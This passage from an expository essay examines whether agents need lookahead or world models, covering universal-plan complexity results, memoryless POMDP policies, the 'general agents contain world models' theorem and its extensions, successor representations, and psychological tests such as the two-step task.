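They required only that a universal plan be "acceptance-complete", meaning that an agent following it reaches the goal in a finite number of steps from every state where the goal is reachable. The route can be long, and the plan need not detect when the goal is unreachable. They proved that, for some families of problems, no plan with polynomial size and running time (growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can meet even this requirement unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes of increasingly hard problems that begins with P and NP, and theorists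 widely believe that it does not collapse to one of its lower levels.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a planning task. The puzzle is to make each of n variables true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause is a condition such as "A or not B or C", and n variables allow at most (2n)^3 = 8n^3 different clauses. In the planning task, the agent sets each variable once and then ticks off the clauses its choices satisfy. The goal is always to have every possible clause ticked, and clauses outside the puzzle's list start out ticked. The puzzle therefore affects only the starting state, so a single universal plan has to handle every puzzle with n variables.

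Following the plan takes at most 8n^3 + 2n steps for n variables, or 8,020 steps for 10 variables. If the plan were also small and fast, then for each n a compact device could quickly solve every 3SAT puzzle with n variables. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1982 that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if such devices existed.

This rules out any small, fast mechanism for these problems, including rules with variables and trained networks. It also rules out small planners that have to answer quickly, so it doesn't show that planning is better than reacting. Hard problems require a lot of memory or a lot of time, and lookahead is one way to use that time.

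Jonsson and Bäckström also proved that dropping either limit is enough. If size doesn't matter, the agent can use a decision tree that checks one fact at a time. With 30 facts, it responds after 30 checks, but the tree has about a billion endpoints. If time doesn't matter, the agent can run a planner at every step, take the first action of the shortest plan and discard the rest. An observer would see only a mapping from states to actions, even though the agent plans explicitly.

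Here the planner must find the shortest plan. Suppose the goal is to turn on switch p, and a second switch, q, is irrelevant. Whether q is on or off, the planner's plan is to flip q and then turn p on. This plan works if the agent completes it, but an agent that replans after every action will flip q forever. Jonsson and Bäckström used this example to justify a condition in their proof. It also shows that an agent can look ahead at every step and still lack strategy persistence.

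Many problems are easier than the worst cases. If a fast algorithm finds the shortest plans for some class of problems, the agent can run it at each step. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström later found that universal plans with access to random numbers can be small and fast for a restricted class of problems, even though planning in that class is in general as hard as it is without the restriction. In experiments, their randomised planner was faster than a standard one on some problems and slower on others.

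### When the same input calls for different actions

The input to the robot on the grid always identified the square it was on. Meeden uses three sequences of numbers to illustrate what a network needs when its input is less informative. The network receives one number at a time and has to produce the next.

| Sequence | Numbers | What determines the next number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 2 3 4 5 1 2 3 4 5 | The current number |
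| B | 1 2 3 4 5 1 3 5 2 4 | The current number and the one before |
| C | 1 2 3 1 2 4 1 2 5 5 | The current number and the two before |

In sequence A, 3 always follows 2. In B, 3 follows 2 if the number before the 2 is 1, and 4 follows if it is 5. In C, the pair 1 2 occurs three times, followed first by 3, then by 4 and last by 5, so the network needs information about what came before the pair.

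A strictly reactive network can get all of A right. If the sequences repeat, it can get at most five numbers out of ten right in B and seven out of ten in C. C is therefore easier than B for a network with no memory, even though C requires the longest memory. A fairly good average score may also hide the fact that the network can never make certain transitions.

For an agent that acts, the corresponding model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which different states can produce the same observation. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) uses "reactive" in the strict sense. Strictly reactive policies are more limited than policies with memory but easier to optimise.

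Suppose a robot starts at random on one of two identical-looking squares, with the goal square between them. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and γ is again 0.9. If it moves into the outer wall, it stays where it is.

- If it always goes right, it succeeds immediately from the left-hand square and never from the right-hand one. The average value is 0.5.
- If it chooses left or right at random on every step, its value V satisfies V = 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9 · V, which gives V ≈ 0.91.
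- If it goes right first, remembers having done so, and then goes left, the average value is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95.

Random choice makes up for most of the missing memory here, and the robot that uses it is still strictly reactive. Littman published early work on memoryless policies in 1994, as did Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan. *Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs using Spectral Methods* (2016) cites research showing that deterministic memoryless policies may perform poorly, while random ones come close to the optimum in many tasks. Littman also showed that finding the best random policy is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) focuses on deterministic policies instead, using a search method that needs less computation on its target problems than the usual gradient methods for random ones.

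Memory can turn the task back into a fully observed one. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes the standard method, in which the agent keeps a belief: a probability for each possible state, given all its past observations and actions. In the two-square example, the belief starts at one half for each square. After a failed move to the right, the robot is certain it is on the right-hand square. If we treat beliefs as the states, the process is fully observed, and an optimal policy maps each belief to an action.

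A controller facing hidden information therefore needs memory, but not lookahead at the moment of decision. A loosely reactive controller can in principle be optimal, but the practical obstacles are severe. An agent needs to know how its actions change the state in order to update its belief. There are also infinitely many possible beliefs, so the problem of size returns. Limiting the agent to a finite memory makes the problem more manageable but may make the policy worse.

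### An evolved bridge-builder

These results show which mappings exist, but not whether evolution or training will find them. Nolfi argued that agents without memory can solve fairly complex tasks, but tasks in which an early action brings a benefit only much later are a harder test.

Robinson, Ellis and Channon set such a task in *Neuroevolution of Agents Capable of Reactive and Deliberative Behaviours* (2007). Their simulated animals live on a 20-by-20 grid and earn a reward only by reaching a resource across a river. They die if they step into a trap or the water, but they can pick up stones and drop them in the river, and each stone turns a square of water into land. Robinson and colleagues thought that reactive mechanisms alone could not solve this task.

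Each animal has two networks. One, called the deliberative network, is a small, strictly reactive feedforward network with four hidden units. Its inputs are what is on the animal's square and whether the animal is carrying a stone. Its outputs make each kind of object attractive, repellent or neutral, and determine whether the animal picks something up or puts it down.

The other network, which they call reactive, is a map with one unit for each square. The activity x_i of square i changes according to

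dx_i/dt = −A · x_i + I_i + Σ w_ij · max(0, x_j).

A is the decay rate, and the sum covers the eight neighbouring squares. The input I_i is +15 for an attractive object, −15 for a repellent one and 0 otherwise. Only positive activity spreads from square to square. The animal moves to the neighbouring square with the highest activity.

When Robinson and colleagues started with a river two squares wide, no animal in the population of 250 earned a reward, so selection had no successful behaviour to favour. They then added two easier maps, one with a finished bridge and one with a river a single square wide. Over 15 simulations, the animals needed an average of 5,700 tournaments to master the finished bridge and about 99,000 to master the other two maps. The slowest population took 437,750.

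The successful animals fetched a stone, carried it to the river, dropped it in, and went back for another until they could cross. In a further test, a wall of traps moved into the path of a half-built bridge, and the animal immediately continued building in another direction.

The feedforward network produces these steps in order without looking ahead. Picking up a stone changes the network's input, which changes what attracts the animal, so carrying the stone serves as a memory outside the network. Neither network predicts that a stone will turn water into land.

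The map, however, does perform a kind of planning. Activity falls with distance from the target, much like the values on the three-by-four grid, but the network recalculates it from the full layout whenever the surroundings change. Activity from the resource reaches the animal only if there is a way across, so it also shows whether a bridge is finished. In effect, the map computes where each neighbouring square leads before the animal moves. This is lookahead for finding routes, in the network that Robinson and colleagues called reactive. Their experiment shows that a strictly reactive network can put subgoals in order, but not that the whole animal can manage without lookahead.

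### Reacting and planning on the same tasks

Controllers with and without lookahead usually differ in other respects too, so a direct comparison may not isolate what lookahead adds. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated prey that had to reach safety without meeting a predator. One version simulated up to 5,000 future states before every move, enough to look about six moves ahead. The other followed "habits". In open or very cluttered surroundings, the two survived about equally often. With a moderate amount of clutter, the planning prey did significantly better, because it could use obstacles to hide and change its route as the predator moved.

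The habits were whole sequences of movements saved from the planner's successful runs. Once the prey had chosen a sequence, it carried it out to the end, wherever the predator went. Even the five-rule car is more responsive. The experiment shows that ignoring what happens along the way hurts performance, but it does not test how well a controller would do if it reacted to the predator's position at every step.

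A Swiss robotics project report, *From locomotion to cognition* (2011), makes a finer comparison between three versions of a simulated robot that hunted another. The first picked the movement that would bring it closest to the prey, the second also predicted where the prey would go, and the third planned a sequence of its own movements to intercept it. The team judged that the better performance of the predictive versions justified their extra complexity, but the report gives no figures. Even the simplest version used a learned model to match movements to desired positions, so it was not strictly reactive.

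*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) compares learning methods with and without a world model. The agent collects food from two patches, and the reward on its nth step in a patch is 30 · e^(−0.01n). To maximise its average reward per step, it should stay in a patch for about 24 steps when the patches are 3 squares apart and about 40 when they are 9 apart.

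DreamerV2, which learns a world model, came close to the optimal times in all four layouts. PPO, a model-free method, stayed in patches far too long and wandered between them. R2D2, also model-free, did not learn the task. Fonseca and colleagues conclude that anticipation, rather than reward maximisation alone, produces efficient foraging, but their evidence is thin because they ran each method only three times and did no tuning.

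DreamerV2 looks ahead only during training, when it uses imagined runs of 15 steps to improve its policy. When the trained agent acts, the policy chooses directly from its current internal state, so the agent is loosely reactive, as is the PPO agent, which also has a memory. The result is evidence that a world model can help an agent learn good responses, but not that the agent needs to look ahead when it acts.

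*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) comes closer to isolating lookahead at the time of decision. Its five tasks were pushing boxes in a simplified Sokoban, fetching a key to open a door, moving a simulated seven-joint robot arm around obstacles, and two kinds of navigation. The strictly reactive policy averaged the outputs of four networks, which had learned by imitating a planner on half of the 20 layouts for each task. The planner had a perfect model of the task and could look ahead by 15%, 30% or 50% of the maximum episode length. Each movement took one unit of time, and each step of a plan took another half unit to compute. A third system learned when to react and when to plan, partly from the reactive networks' uncertainty.

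The table gives the average return for each approach. A return closer to zero means the agent reached the goal faster. The last column shows how often the switching system chose to react.

| Task | Always react | Short plans | Medium plans | Long plans | Learned switching | Choices to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | −133.0 | −306.1 | −44.7 | −59.8 | −24.3 | 44.4% |
| Key and door | −135.2 | −126.7 | −27.2 | −32.0 | −25.1 | 23.8% |
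| Robot arm | −132.4 | −51.0 | −70.7 | −30.0 | −12.2 | 77.0% |
| Maze | −56.2 | −89.6 | −37.8 | −24.5 | −19.3 | 51.1% |
| Open navigation | −140.8 | −41.2 | −45.4 | −46.9 | −39.6 | 20.0% |

A controller that always reacted did much worse than the best planner on every task. But in box pushing and the maze, planning only a few steps ahead did worse than not planning at all. Combining reaction and planning worked best, and the robot arm needed a plan for less than a quarter of its choices.

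The reactive policy's poor scores come largely from layouts it had not trained on. When Labiosa and Hanna used only familiar layouts, the switching system stopped planning. The planner also had a model that was always correct, an advantage few real robots have. When the researchers added a little random noise to the movements, the switching system's choices to react rose from about 45% to 70%, mainly because long plans became unreliable. The planner carried out each plan to the end without checking it, so errors accumulated.

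In a final experiment on box pushing, the key task and the maze, the reactive networks kept learning from the planner's moves. The switching system planned less and less, and eventually only reacted. This is much like Schoppers' cache, which a planner fills as new situations arise. The stored responses were enough once they covered the layouts in the experiment, but a sufficiently different layout would presumably make the system plan again.

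## Does competence at many goals require a model of the future?

Labiosa and Hanna's reactive networks did not need a planner once their stored responses covered every layout. Covering every goal is harder. A controller that can pursue thousands of goals in the same surroundings needs a suitable response for each. Together, these responses might contain most of the facts a planner would use, even if the controller never looks ahead.

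Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned this idea into a theorem. They contrast it with Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no other model. The theorem concerns which actions an agent chooses, not how it chooses them, so it covers strictly reactive agents, loosely reactive agents and planners.

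### What the theorem assumes

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) stay the same over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, and always knows which state it is in.

A simple goal specifies some states or actions and whether they should occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also be a chain of such subgoals in a fixed order, or a choice of several chains, any one of which the agent can complete to achieve the goal. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest chain. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair takes five steps, this goal has depth 5.

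The agent must be competent at every goal of depth n or less. For each one,

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · (the highest probability any policy could reach),

where δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent has to succeed at least 60% of the time. The theorem also assumes a deterministic policy, which always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

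From such a policy, an outsider can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a probability of 0.5, the formula guarantees an error of 0.05 or less once a perfect agent can handle goals of depth 201. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9) has to handle depth 2,001 for the same guarantee. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

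The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, it still allows an error of 0.014 for a perfect agent at depth 101, which is larger than P itself. Such an agent may not need to represent that the event ever happens.

### Reading a probability from choices

Suppose a robot is practising at a doorway with a raised sill. Each time it drives forward, it gets over the sill with probability p = 0.7, and then it returns for another attempt. An outsider who doesn't know p gives the robot a goal with two options:

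- Turn left first, then get over the sill on each of the next r attempts.
- Turn right first, then fail on the next attempt.

The robot can't fail on purpose, because every attempt has to be the same forward movement. It can only choose the option that is more likely to come true.

| r | Chance of r successes in a row | Chance of one failure | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | left |
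| 2 | 0.49 | 0.30 | left |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.30 | left |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.30 | right |

A perfect robot turns left until r reaches 4. The outsider can then infer that p³ is at least 1 − p and p⁴ is at most 1 − p, which puts p between about 0.68 and 0.72. Longer sequences would narrow the range. An imperfect robot with δ = 0.25 may first turn right anywhere from r = 3 to r = 5, so the outsider can infer less about p.

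The main proof by Richens and colleagues uses a similar choice, between at most k successes in a fixed number of attempts and more than k. With ten attempts, the chance of more than six successes is 65% and the chance of more than seven is 38%. A perfect robot therefore switches options at k = 7, from which the outsider can infer that p is between about 0.65 and 0.74. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt has two subgoals (driving forward at the doorway, then ending up on the required side) and the first move adds one more. The outsider repeats the procedure for every state, action and outcome to build a complete model.

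In both versions, the robot's best course after its first move is to return to the doorway and drive forward, whichever option it chose. The outsider therefore learns about p only from that first move.

### Immediate goals, and a robot with two goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that there is an exception. If an agent is perfect at every goal that it must achieve on the next step, but not necessarily at longer goals, its policy implies no limit on any transition probability. The agent's choice shows only that the chosen action is at least as likely to succeed as the others, not how likely it is to succeed. For example, when a robot drives forward to reach a mat, driving forward might succeed 90% of the time and turning 20%, or both might succeed 1% of the time. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same results, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities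 are.

Carbot comes close to this exception because its reward depended on the change in brightness after each move. It also violates several of the theorem's assumptions. Its position varied continuously, its sensors didn't identify that position, and its motor bits were partly random. Even if Carbot met these assumptions, it would still have only two goals.

A simple example is a robot that moves across a floor of squares and always knows where it is. Its two goals are to reach the light eventually and to reach the far corner eventually. Each move succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. For each goal, the robot stores one arrow per square showing which way to move. The best arrows are the same whether p is 0.3 or 0.9, and a robot that follows them is certain to arrive. An outsider could therefore learn something about the layout from the arrows, but nothing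 about p. Both goals are easy, because without a time limit even a robot that wandered at random would eventually reach both places.

To find out p, the outsider would have to give the robot goals such as "succeed three times in a row or fail once", which a single goal unit with two settings can't convey. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think carbot's plan-like behaviour required a world model. It is more relevant to systems that follow a wide range of instructions, if they are competent enough.

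### Containing, representing and using a model

"World model" still has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from learned simulators to video generators, and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. This makes it easy to confuse three claims:

- Containing: an outsider who knows the agent's policy can work out a model of the environment from it.
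- Representing: something inside the network stands for what each action leads to.
- Using: the network relies on this model for lookahead.

The theorem establishes that a competent agent contains a model. A lookup table for the doorway robot shows how simple that model can be. The table has four entries: left for r = 1, 2 and 3, and right for r = 4. These entries determine p to within a few hundredths, but none of them represents p or predicts what will happen when the robot drives forward. Evolution or a trainer could have filled in the table by trial and error.

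Richens and colleagues also argue that the activity of any sufficiently capable network must encode a world model, because the network's policy is a function of that activity. The information must be somewhere in the network, but an outside observer obtains it by comparing responses to many goals. The network receives only one goal at a time, and its activity only has to determine whether it turns left or right in response to that goal.

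There is a better argument that such a network would represent a model, though it is not part of the theorem. The number of possible goals grows enormously with depth, so no network could store a separate response to each. A network that does well at most of them has probably learned something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes implicit world models of this general kind, in which the structure of a network's representations encodes knowledge of the world and no separate part simulates what will happen.

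The theorem also does not show that the network uses a model for lookahead, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. The proof is about what an agent must have learned, not what it does when it acts, although the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), could suggest otherwise. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) similarly distinguishes a world model, which describes the consequences of actions, from a planner, which chooses among actions. A video generator, for example, may be a world model without a planner.

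The experiments in the 2025 paper don't close these gaps. Richens and colleagues built agents for a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and gave them between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals that involved up to 50 repetitions, the average error of the extracted probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's competence condition. But these agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it. The results therefore show that an outsider can recover a model from a planner's choices, but not whether it would be as easy to recover one from a network produced by model-free training.

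The theorem is still more informative than Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's similar "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which supposedly proves that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in that theorem is just a deterministic policy, which might take the same action in every state. Their own theorem recovers the environment's actual probabilities.

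### Extensions and limits

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. His version covers agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. His method needs this limit because an agent that tossed a coin for its first move would have at least half the best possible chance of achieving each goal in the proof, and nothing could be learned from its choices. He also showed that goals with just two alternatives, like those in the doorway table, are enough.

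Cifuentes also extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully observe. Oddly, it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. After the first move, wandering at random is as good as any other policy, because there is no deadline. The agent has to judge which of two events is more likely, but it doesn't have to navigate. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, and that it does fail in some environments if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe.

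This seems to me the most serious limitation for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about planning.

 An agent could satisfy the theorem by being good at comparing odds, with no skill at finding routes or ordering subgoals.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether real agents could meet the competence condition. They prove that, for any fixed δ below 1, an imperfect policy that is deterministic and strictly reactive will fail the condition on some sufficiently deep goal, because small errors compound. An agent that achieves each subgoal 99% as often as an optimal agent would complete a chain of 500 such subgoals less than 1% as often. This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but it means the error formula can't guarantee an ever more accurate model for an imperfect agent of this kind as depth increases.

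Lu and colleagues therefore look for guarantees about single transitions. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on one transition, its choices determine that probability with an error of at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ), for δ below one half.

In their example at depth 100, this gives a bound of 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the earlier formula. However, identifying the transitions that qualify requires the true probability or a good estimate of it. The method can therefore be used to check an agent in a known test environment, but it can't be used to learn how an unknown environment works.

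Without such a check, an outsider can infer a false model from an agent's behaviour. Suppose the doorway robot prefers three successes in a row to one failure, but p is really 0.5. It has chosen a 12.5% chance over a 50% chance, but an outsider who assumed it was competent would conclude that p was at least 0.68. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, somebody can always construct a false model in which the same behaviour looks competent.

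### Storing expected visits

The successor representation, which stores expected future visits to each state, is a useful case between containing a model and using one for lookahead. *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) credits it to Peter Dayan's 1993 work. The stored counts are calculated on the assumption that the agent keeps its present policy.

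Suppose a robot always moves from A to B to C, after which the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.5, a visit one step away counts for 0.5 and a visit two steps away counts for 0.25.

| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If C holds a reward of 8 and the other states hold none, the weighted sum of rewards gives A a value of 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the reward moves to B, the value of A becomes 0.5 × 8 = 4 as soon as the robot learns of the change. The robot doesn't have to travel the route again or imagine doing so.

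Now suppose the reward is back at C, but someone closes the door between B and C, so the episode ends at B. The true value of A is 0. The robot's table still has 0.25 in the column for C, so the robot still values A at 2 and would turn down a guaranteed reward of 1 to start along the route. A planner that learned about the door would change one fact in its model, that B leads to C, and immediately recalculate A's value.

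The robot has to correct its table through experience, using temporal-difference learning. After each move, it adjusts the row of the state it left towards one visit to that state plus half the row of the next state. Even if it makes each correction in full, it needs two trips. On the first, it learns at B that C no longer follows, and this correction reaches the row for A only on the second.

The successor representation is also limited in how well it can adapt to new rewards. Suppose a side path leads from B to D, but the robot has always gone on to C instead. Its expected number of visits to D is 0, so a reward of 8 at D adds nothing to the value of A, although the robot could get that reward by turning off at B. As *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) points out, a new reward can change which policy is best, and the successor representation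 alone doesn't readily show what the new policy should be.

The three claims about world models come apart clearly here. *Successor Representation Active Inference* (2022) writes the table as a sum,

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …,

where I is the identity matrix, γ is the discount and T holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step under the present policy. An outsider who knows M and γ can reverse the calculation:

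T = (I − M⁻¹) / γ.

For the table above, this recovers exactly the moves from A to B and from B to C. The successor representation therefore contains a model of where the robot's habits lead, and its entries explicitly represent future visits. But the robot only multiplies and adds stored numbers when it decides, so it is still loosely reactive.

*Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) describes a version of the successor representation that partially adapts when the transitions between states change, even without replaying earlier experience.

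## Can tests of behaviour tell planning from its imitation?

A robot that stores how often it expects to visit each place adapts at once when a reward moves, but not when a door closes. A planner can adapt to either change once it learns of it. This difference suggests a behavioural test for lookahead, in which an experimenter changes one fact about the world and watches what the agent does before it can learn from the consequences.

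Psychologists have built tests on this principle for decades. They distinguish model-based choice, which is made by looking ahead, from model-free choice, which relies on stored values and so is reactive in a loose sense.

### Spoiling the reward

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson introduced outcome devaluation in experiments with rats in the early 1980s. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers. The animal learns that the left lever delivers pellets of one flavour and the right lever pellets of another. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers. Afterwards, the animal can press either lever, but neither delivers food any more.

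Suppose two levers deliver differently flavoured foods and both have a stored value of 0.8 when the experimenter pairs the left lever's flavour with illness. A model-free animal has never fallen ill after pressing the left lever, so both values are still 0.8 and it presses the two levers equally. A planner predicts that the left lever leads to a flavour it no longer wants, so it presses the right one. The experimenter withholds the food during the test because a single taste could teach a model-free animal to avoid the left lever. The second lever helps rule out a general loss of appetite, which would reduce pressing on both.

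Animals usually pass this test early in training. After much more training, under some conditions, they keep pressing for food they no longer want, and psychologists call the action a habit.

To pass a devaluation test, an animal must link each lever to its particular flavour, but it could have stored that link as a prediction and multiplied it by the flavour's new value. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* makes this point about the successor representation, which allows seemingly model-based choices with computations much like those of model-free learning. Devaluation therefore detects a stored value that has lost all connection with its source, but it doesn't distinguish stored predictions from lookahead.

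### Changing the reward or the route

Ida Momennejad and colleagues addressed this gap in 2017 by comparing changes of reward with changes of route. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task of this kind, in which people first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. For example, 1 → 3 → 5 might end in a reward of 10, and 2 → 4 → 6 in a reward of 1. Next, they see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the routes changed. Finally, they choose between pictures 1 and 2, which they have not seen since the first phase.

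| Change | What people see in the second phase | Stored values | Stored expected visits | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 3 → 5, worth 1; 4 → 6, worth 10 | choose 1 | choose 2 | choose 2 |
| Route | 3 → 6, worth 1; 4 → 5, worth 10 | choose 1 | choose 1 | choose 2 |

The better choice is 2 in both cases. Researchers traditionally took success after either change as a sign of model-based learning, but the last two columns differ only after the route change.

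According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Momennejad and colleagues found that people have difficulty when the route changes, and described this as a subtler, more cognitive kind of habit. The finding suggests that some apparently planned human choices use stored predictions. However, a planner that learned new rewards quickly and new routes slowly would have the same difficulty. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner as one of its rival models, with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes.

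### The two-step task

Each of these tests gives one informative choice per change. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that gives an informative choice on almost every trial. A person first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A usually leads to state a and option B to state b, but on 30% of trials the opposite happens. Psychologists call the usual result a common transition and the other a rare one. In the state they reach, the person chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning keep drifting, so there is always something to learn.

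The most informative trial is one in which a rare transition leads to a reward. Someone chooses A, unexpectedly lands in b, and wins. Model-free learning strengthens A because it led to a reward. A planner raises its estimate of b's value, works out that B is more likely to lead there, and switches to B.

The arithmetic is short if we leave out the second choice. Suppose every value starts at 0.5 and the learner moves a value halfway towards each new result, counting a reward as 1 and no reward as 0. The model-free learner changes only the value of A. The planner changes only the value V of the state it reached, then calculates

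value of A = 0.7 · V(a) + 0.3 · V(b),

value of B = 0.3 · V(a) + 0.7 · V(b).

| After choosing A | Model-free values of A and B | Next choice | Planner's values of A and B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.75 and 0.50 | A | 0.675 and 0.575 | A |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.25 and 0.50 | B | 0.325 and 0.425 | B |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.75 and 0.50 | A | 0.575 and 0.675 | B |
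| Rare transition, no reward | 0.25 and 0.50 | B | 0.425 and 0.325 | A |

The two learners differ only after rare transitions, when reward has the opposite effect on the planner's next choice. This reversal, which statisticians call an interaction between reward and transition, is the planner's signature.

Seventeen people each did about 200 trials, and as a group they showed both patterns. Reward made them more likely to repeat a choice, but this effect also depended on the type of transition. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixes the two kinds of value, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Individuals varied a good deal, and only 10 of the 17 showed the interaction expected of a planner.

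Planning hardly improves performance on this task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best model-free learner won on 55.8% of trials and the best planner on 55.7%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also finds no gain in accuracy from planning. People therefore have little reason to make the effort, and may be able to plan better than their scores suggest. Researchers still use versions of the task to measure planning, for instance in the mental health studies that *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* brings together.

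### Sophisticated habits

Animals need a clearer incentive, so Akam and colleagues simulated an easier version of the task. Common transitions occurred 80% of the time, and there was no second choice. One of the two states gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The best planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the best ordinary model-free learner on 59.4%.

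But in this version the ordinary model-free learner also showed the planner's interaction, although it ignored transitions. A rewarded rare transition occurs on 4% of trials when the learner chooses the better option (0.2 × 0.2) and on 16% when it chooses the worse one (0.2 × 0.8). These events therefore come disproportionately from trials on which the learner chose the worse option. It tends to do so when its preference is weak, and it is then more likely to switch on the next trial anyway. The false signature disappeared when Akam and colleagues added a term to the analysis for whether the previous choice had been the better one.

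They then built two learners without lookahead that caused more trouble. One uses the place of the last reward as a cue. Its memory holds only the state it reached on the previous trial and whether it won there, and it learns by model-free reward what to choose in each of the four possible cases:

- Won in a: choose A.
- Won in b: choose B.
- Lost in a: choose B.
- Lost in b: choose A.

If this learner chooses A, makes a rare transition to b and wins, it chooses B next time, exactly as the planner does, but without working out where B leads. The rule works because b is probably the good state at the moment and B usually leads to b, but the learner stores only the choice that follows from those facts. An experimenter can still distinguish it from a planner by examining trials before the last one, which affect a planner's choices but not this learner's.

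The other learner avoids even this weakness by keeping a running estimate of which state is currently good. If it starts undecided and wins in b, its estimated probability that b is the good state rises to 0.79, allowing for a 2% chance that the states have just swapped. A second win in b raises the estimate to 0.92. The learner then follows a fixed rule of choosing A if a is probably good and B if b is. Its choices depend on many past trials, with older ones counting for less, and it wins about as often as the planner.

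Akam and colleagues could still tell this learner from a planner by fitting models of both to the choices and comparing how well each predicted them. But unlike researchers studying people or rats, they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials for each kind of learner and knew that one of the models was exactly right.

Akam and colleagues don't think these habits explain most of the human results, because people in the original experiments did only about 200 trials and were told beforehand how the task worked. The worry is greater for animals, which usually train for much longer. It may also apply to people after long practice, when a distracting second task no longer disrupts their apparently model-based choices. Akam and colleagues grant that an estimate of the hidden state is a form of world model, which lets the learner approximate a planner's choices without simulating anything.

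One remedy is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that A starts to lead mostly to b. The rule "won in b, choose B" then fails. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a task of this kind, partly to block such habits. A richer habit could in principle still work, but it would have to track both which state is good and which way the transitions currently run, and store a response for each of the four combinations. This is much harder to learn, so lookahead becomes a better explanation of success, although the reversal doesn't rule out every alternative.

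### A network trained by reward

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) found the planner's signature in a recurrent network that, unlike the simulated learners, had no state descriptions designed by people and relied only on its training. The network had 48 memory units, and at each step it received its current observation, last action and last reward. Model-free training adjusted its weights over 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. Common transitions occurred 80% of the time. One second-stage state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities had a 2.5% chance of swapping on each trial.

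Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and ran 300 more episodes. The network still adjusted its choices in response to each win and loss, which it could do only through changes in its internal activity. After rare transitions it chose as a planner would, and by the usual analysis its behaviour was purely model-based, unlike that of the people Daw and colleagues tested. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier paper from the same research, had called this a surprising effect of model-free training.

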